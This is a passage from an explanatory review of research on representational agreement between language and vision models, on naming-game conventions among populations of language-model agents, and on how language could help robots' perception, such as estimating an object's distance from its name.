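Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the score fell from 0.135 in a collection of 1,024 pairs to 0.008 in one of 15 million. In a small collection, both models might match a car with the only other car, but in a large one, the vision model might choose cars in the same pose while the language model chooses captions about the same make. Agreement between two vision models or two language models held up much better as the collection grew. Agreement between language and vision models also remained stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the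 nearest ten.

Language and vision models agree about broad categories but not about fine distinctions. Richer descriptions of the pictures increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. With these descriptions, agreement between language and vision models was 83% to 92% as high as agreement between two vision models on a measure dominated by the broadest differences, but only 51% to 58% as high on a measure that ranks every pair of pictures by similarity. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models occupy distinct *Umwelten*.

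They also found that among recent language models, those that do better on reasoning tests no longer resemble vision models more closely. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, scores on a general knowledge test correlated with agreement with a vision model at 0.66 when the captions were detailed and written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut those captions to a tenth of their length, but only 0.46 with noisy captions from Wikipedia. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate with agreement.

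Language models that know more about the world therefore seem to represent it more like a vision model does. But Herbst and colleagues also used collections of 1,024 pairs, so their results concern the broad structure that Koepke and colleagues accept. Even for this structure, agreement was a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

### What else could explain the results

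The collective world model hypothesis predicts most of these findings. It implies that text models should contain some information about the senses, broadly resemble vision models, and lack what people do not put into words. But a simpler explanation predicts the same things. If people describe what they perceive, their text will contain information about the world, however their words arose. The evidence here therefore does not test the hypothesis's claim that words emerged by decentralized Bayesian inference.

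The weak results for movement count slightly against the claim that language takes the form that best predicts people's experience, because people constantly need to predict what their own bodies will do. A defender of the claim could reply that people can learn this without anyone else's help, so they have little need for words about it.

The Platonic hypothesis also predicts agreement between language and vision, because the same world produces both kinds of data. The two hypotheses differ more about the limits of that agreement. If text contains only what people have put into words, agreement should stop improving at some point, as it did when descriptions got longer. Such a limit fits the collective hypothesis well, but Huh and colleagues also expected one where text and pictures contain different information.

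A language model's own learning biases could also produce humanlike categories. In *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (2025), Gemini and Llama models learned artificial color vocabularies and passed them on over simulated generations. The paper attributes the resulting categories to a bias toward efficient compression, which means using few words without losing too much information about color. A model with this bias could develop categories like people's without copying them, although it may have acquired the bias from human text. *Language writ large* suggests instead that constraints inherent in language at scale explain some of the apparent understanding of ChatGPT, which the paper says has no sensorimotor grounding. This explanation is hard to distinguish from the collective hypothesis, because people's experience of the world could have produced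 those constraints.

### Naming games among language models

Language models can also create their own conventions. In 2025, Ashery and colleagues had populations of language models play a naming game in pairs. The models settled on shared words without any central authority, and the groups developed biases that their members did not have individually.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues studied groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (October 2026). In each round, two agents each chose one of two words, and both scored if their words matched. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. To make such large groups practical, the researchers used tables of how often each of four models would choose each word after every possible sequence of recent results.

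Most groups reached a consensus, but who could talk to whom affected how quickly they agreed and sometimes which word won. With GPT-4o's choices between "she" and "he", "she" won every run in the larger groups when all agents could meet. When each agent had only four partners, "he" won 95% of runs with 10,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. A committed minority could also overturn an established word. On the most uneven network, this typically took 3% of the group if the minority were the best-connected agents, 16% if they were chosen at random and 35% if they were poorly connected.

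The words in this game are not tied to perception, because the agents have no object in front of them and "she" does not refer to anyone. The game therefore lacks the half of a symbol emergence system in which agents form categories from their own senses. The agents do inherit something from society, since their initial preferences come from text that people wrote, but the game tests only whether they can coordinate.

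In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) added objects for the agents to name. They imagined robots exploring another planet and generated pictures of strange creatures, rocks and artifacts that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Each agent had a copy of the vision network CLIP, a private memory of pictures and words, and a language model that handled only text. A speaker named a picture with an invented word, the hearer chose its own word for the same picture, and both found out whether the words matched.

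Groups of up to 20 agents reached at least 95% consensus in every setting. This took an average of 16 rounds for two agents with three pictures and 4,572 rounds for 20 agents with ten. In this game, CLIP ties each word to perception by matching new pictures to similar ones in the agent's memory, and the language model never processes the pictures. CLIP learned from pictures with human captions, so even these agents start with a human-supplied connection between vision and language. CLIP also lets the agents link their invented words to English ones such as "rock" and "creature".

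The agents create new names for things they can tell apart visually. But because the network is frozen, the names cannot change how the agents see, and much simpler agents have reached consensus in naming games since the 1990s. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the language model itself contributes any knowledge of the world.

### Language as a regularizer in robots

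If text contains a compressed record of human experience, a robot could use it for more than following instructions. In *Collective Predictive Coding and World Models in LLMs* (2026), a plenary talk at the robotics conference IEEE SII, Taniguchi lists four uses of language for robots: communicating with people, making plans, looking up common sense, and regularizing their internal representations, including those involved in low-level perception.

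A proximity sensor shows how this last use could work. The sensor shines light at an object and measures how much comes back. Suppose the reading equals the object's reflectance divided by the square of its distance in centimeters. A reading of 0.05 could come from a white plate with a reflectance of 0.8 at 4 cm or a black tire with a reflectance of 0.2 at 2 cm. The name of the object therefore changes the robot's estimate of its distance. Taniguchi's talk cites a 2024 study by Osada and colleagues that used vision-language models to estimate reflectance for this kind of sensor.

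In this example, the name acts as a prior during perception. Regularization during training can also have a lasting effect, as it did in the simulated agents that learned from raw images.

*System 0/1/2/3* includes this idea in a larger framework for designing robots. The framework covers fast thought, slow thought, group-level cognition and System 0, which is the body's own physics. For example, a walking machine can stay upright because of its mechanical design, without motors or a computer. Taniguchi proposes that robots should combine all four systems and align their own world models with society's, but the paper does not show that this alignment improves robots.

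Current robots provide only indirect evidence. Systems such as π0.5 start from models pretrained on pictures and text, but their success could come from the pictures and the robot's own training data, so it does not show how much language improved their low-level representations. The experiment in which two simulated agents drew a star together is a closer test, since communication helped the agents most when their senses were poor. But they developed their messages for that task and inherited nothing from human language.

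Language will probably help robots least with force and movement, where text-only models were least like people. A robot might learn from text that ripe peaches bruise easily, but it still has to learn from its own sensors how hard it can squeeze one.
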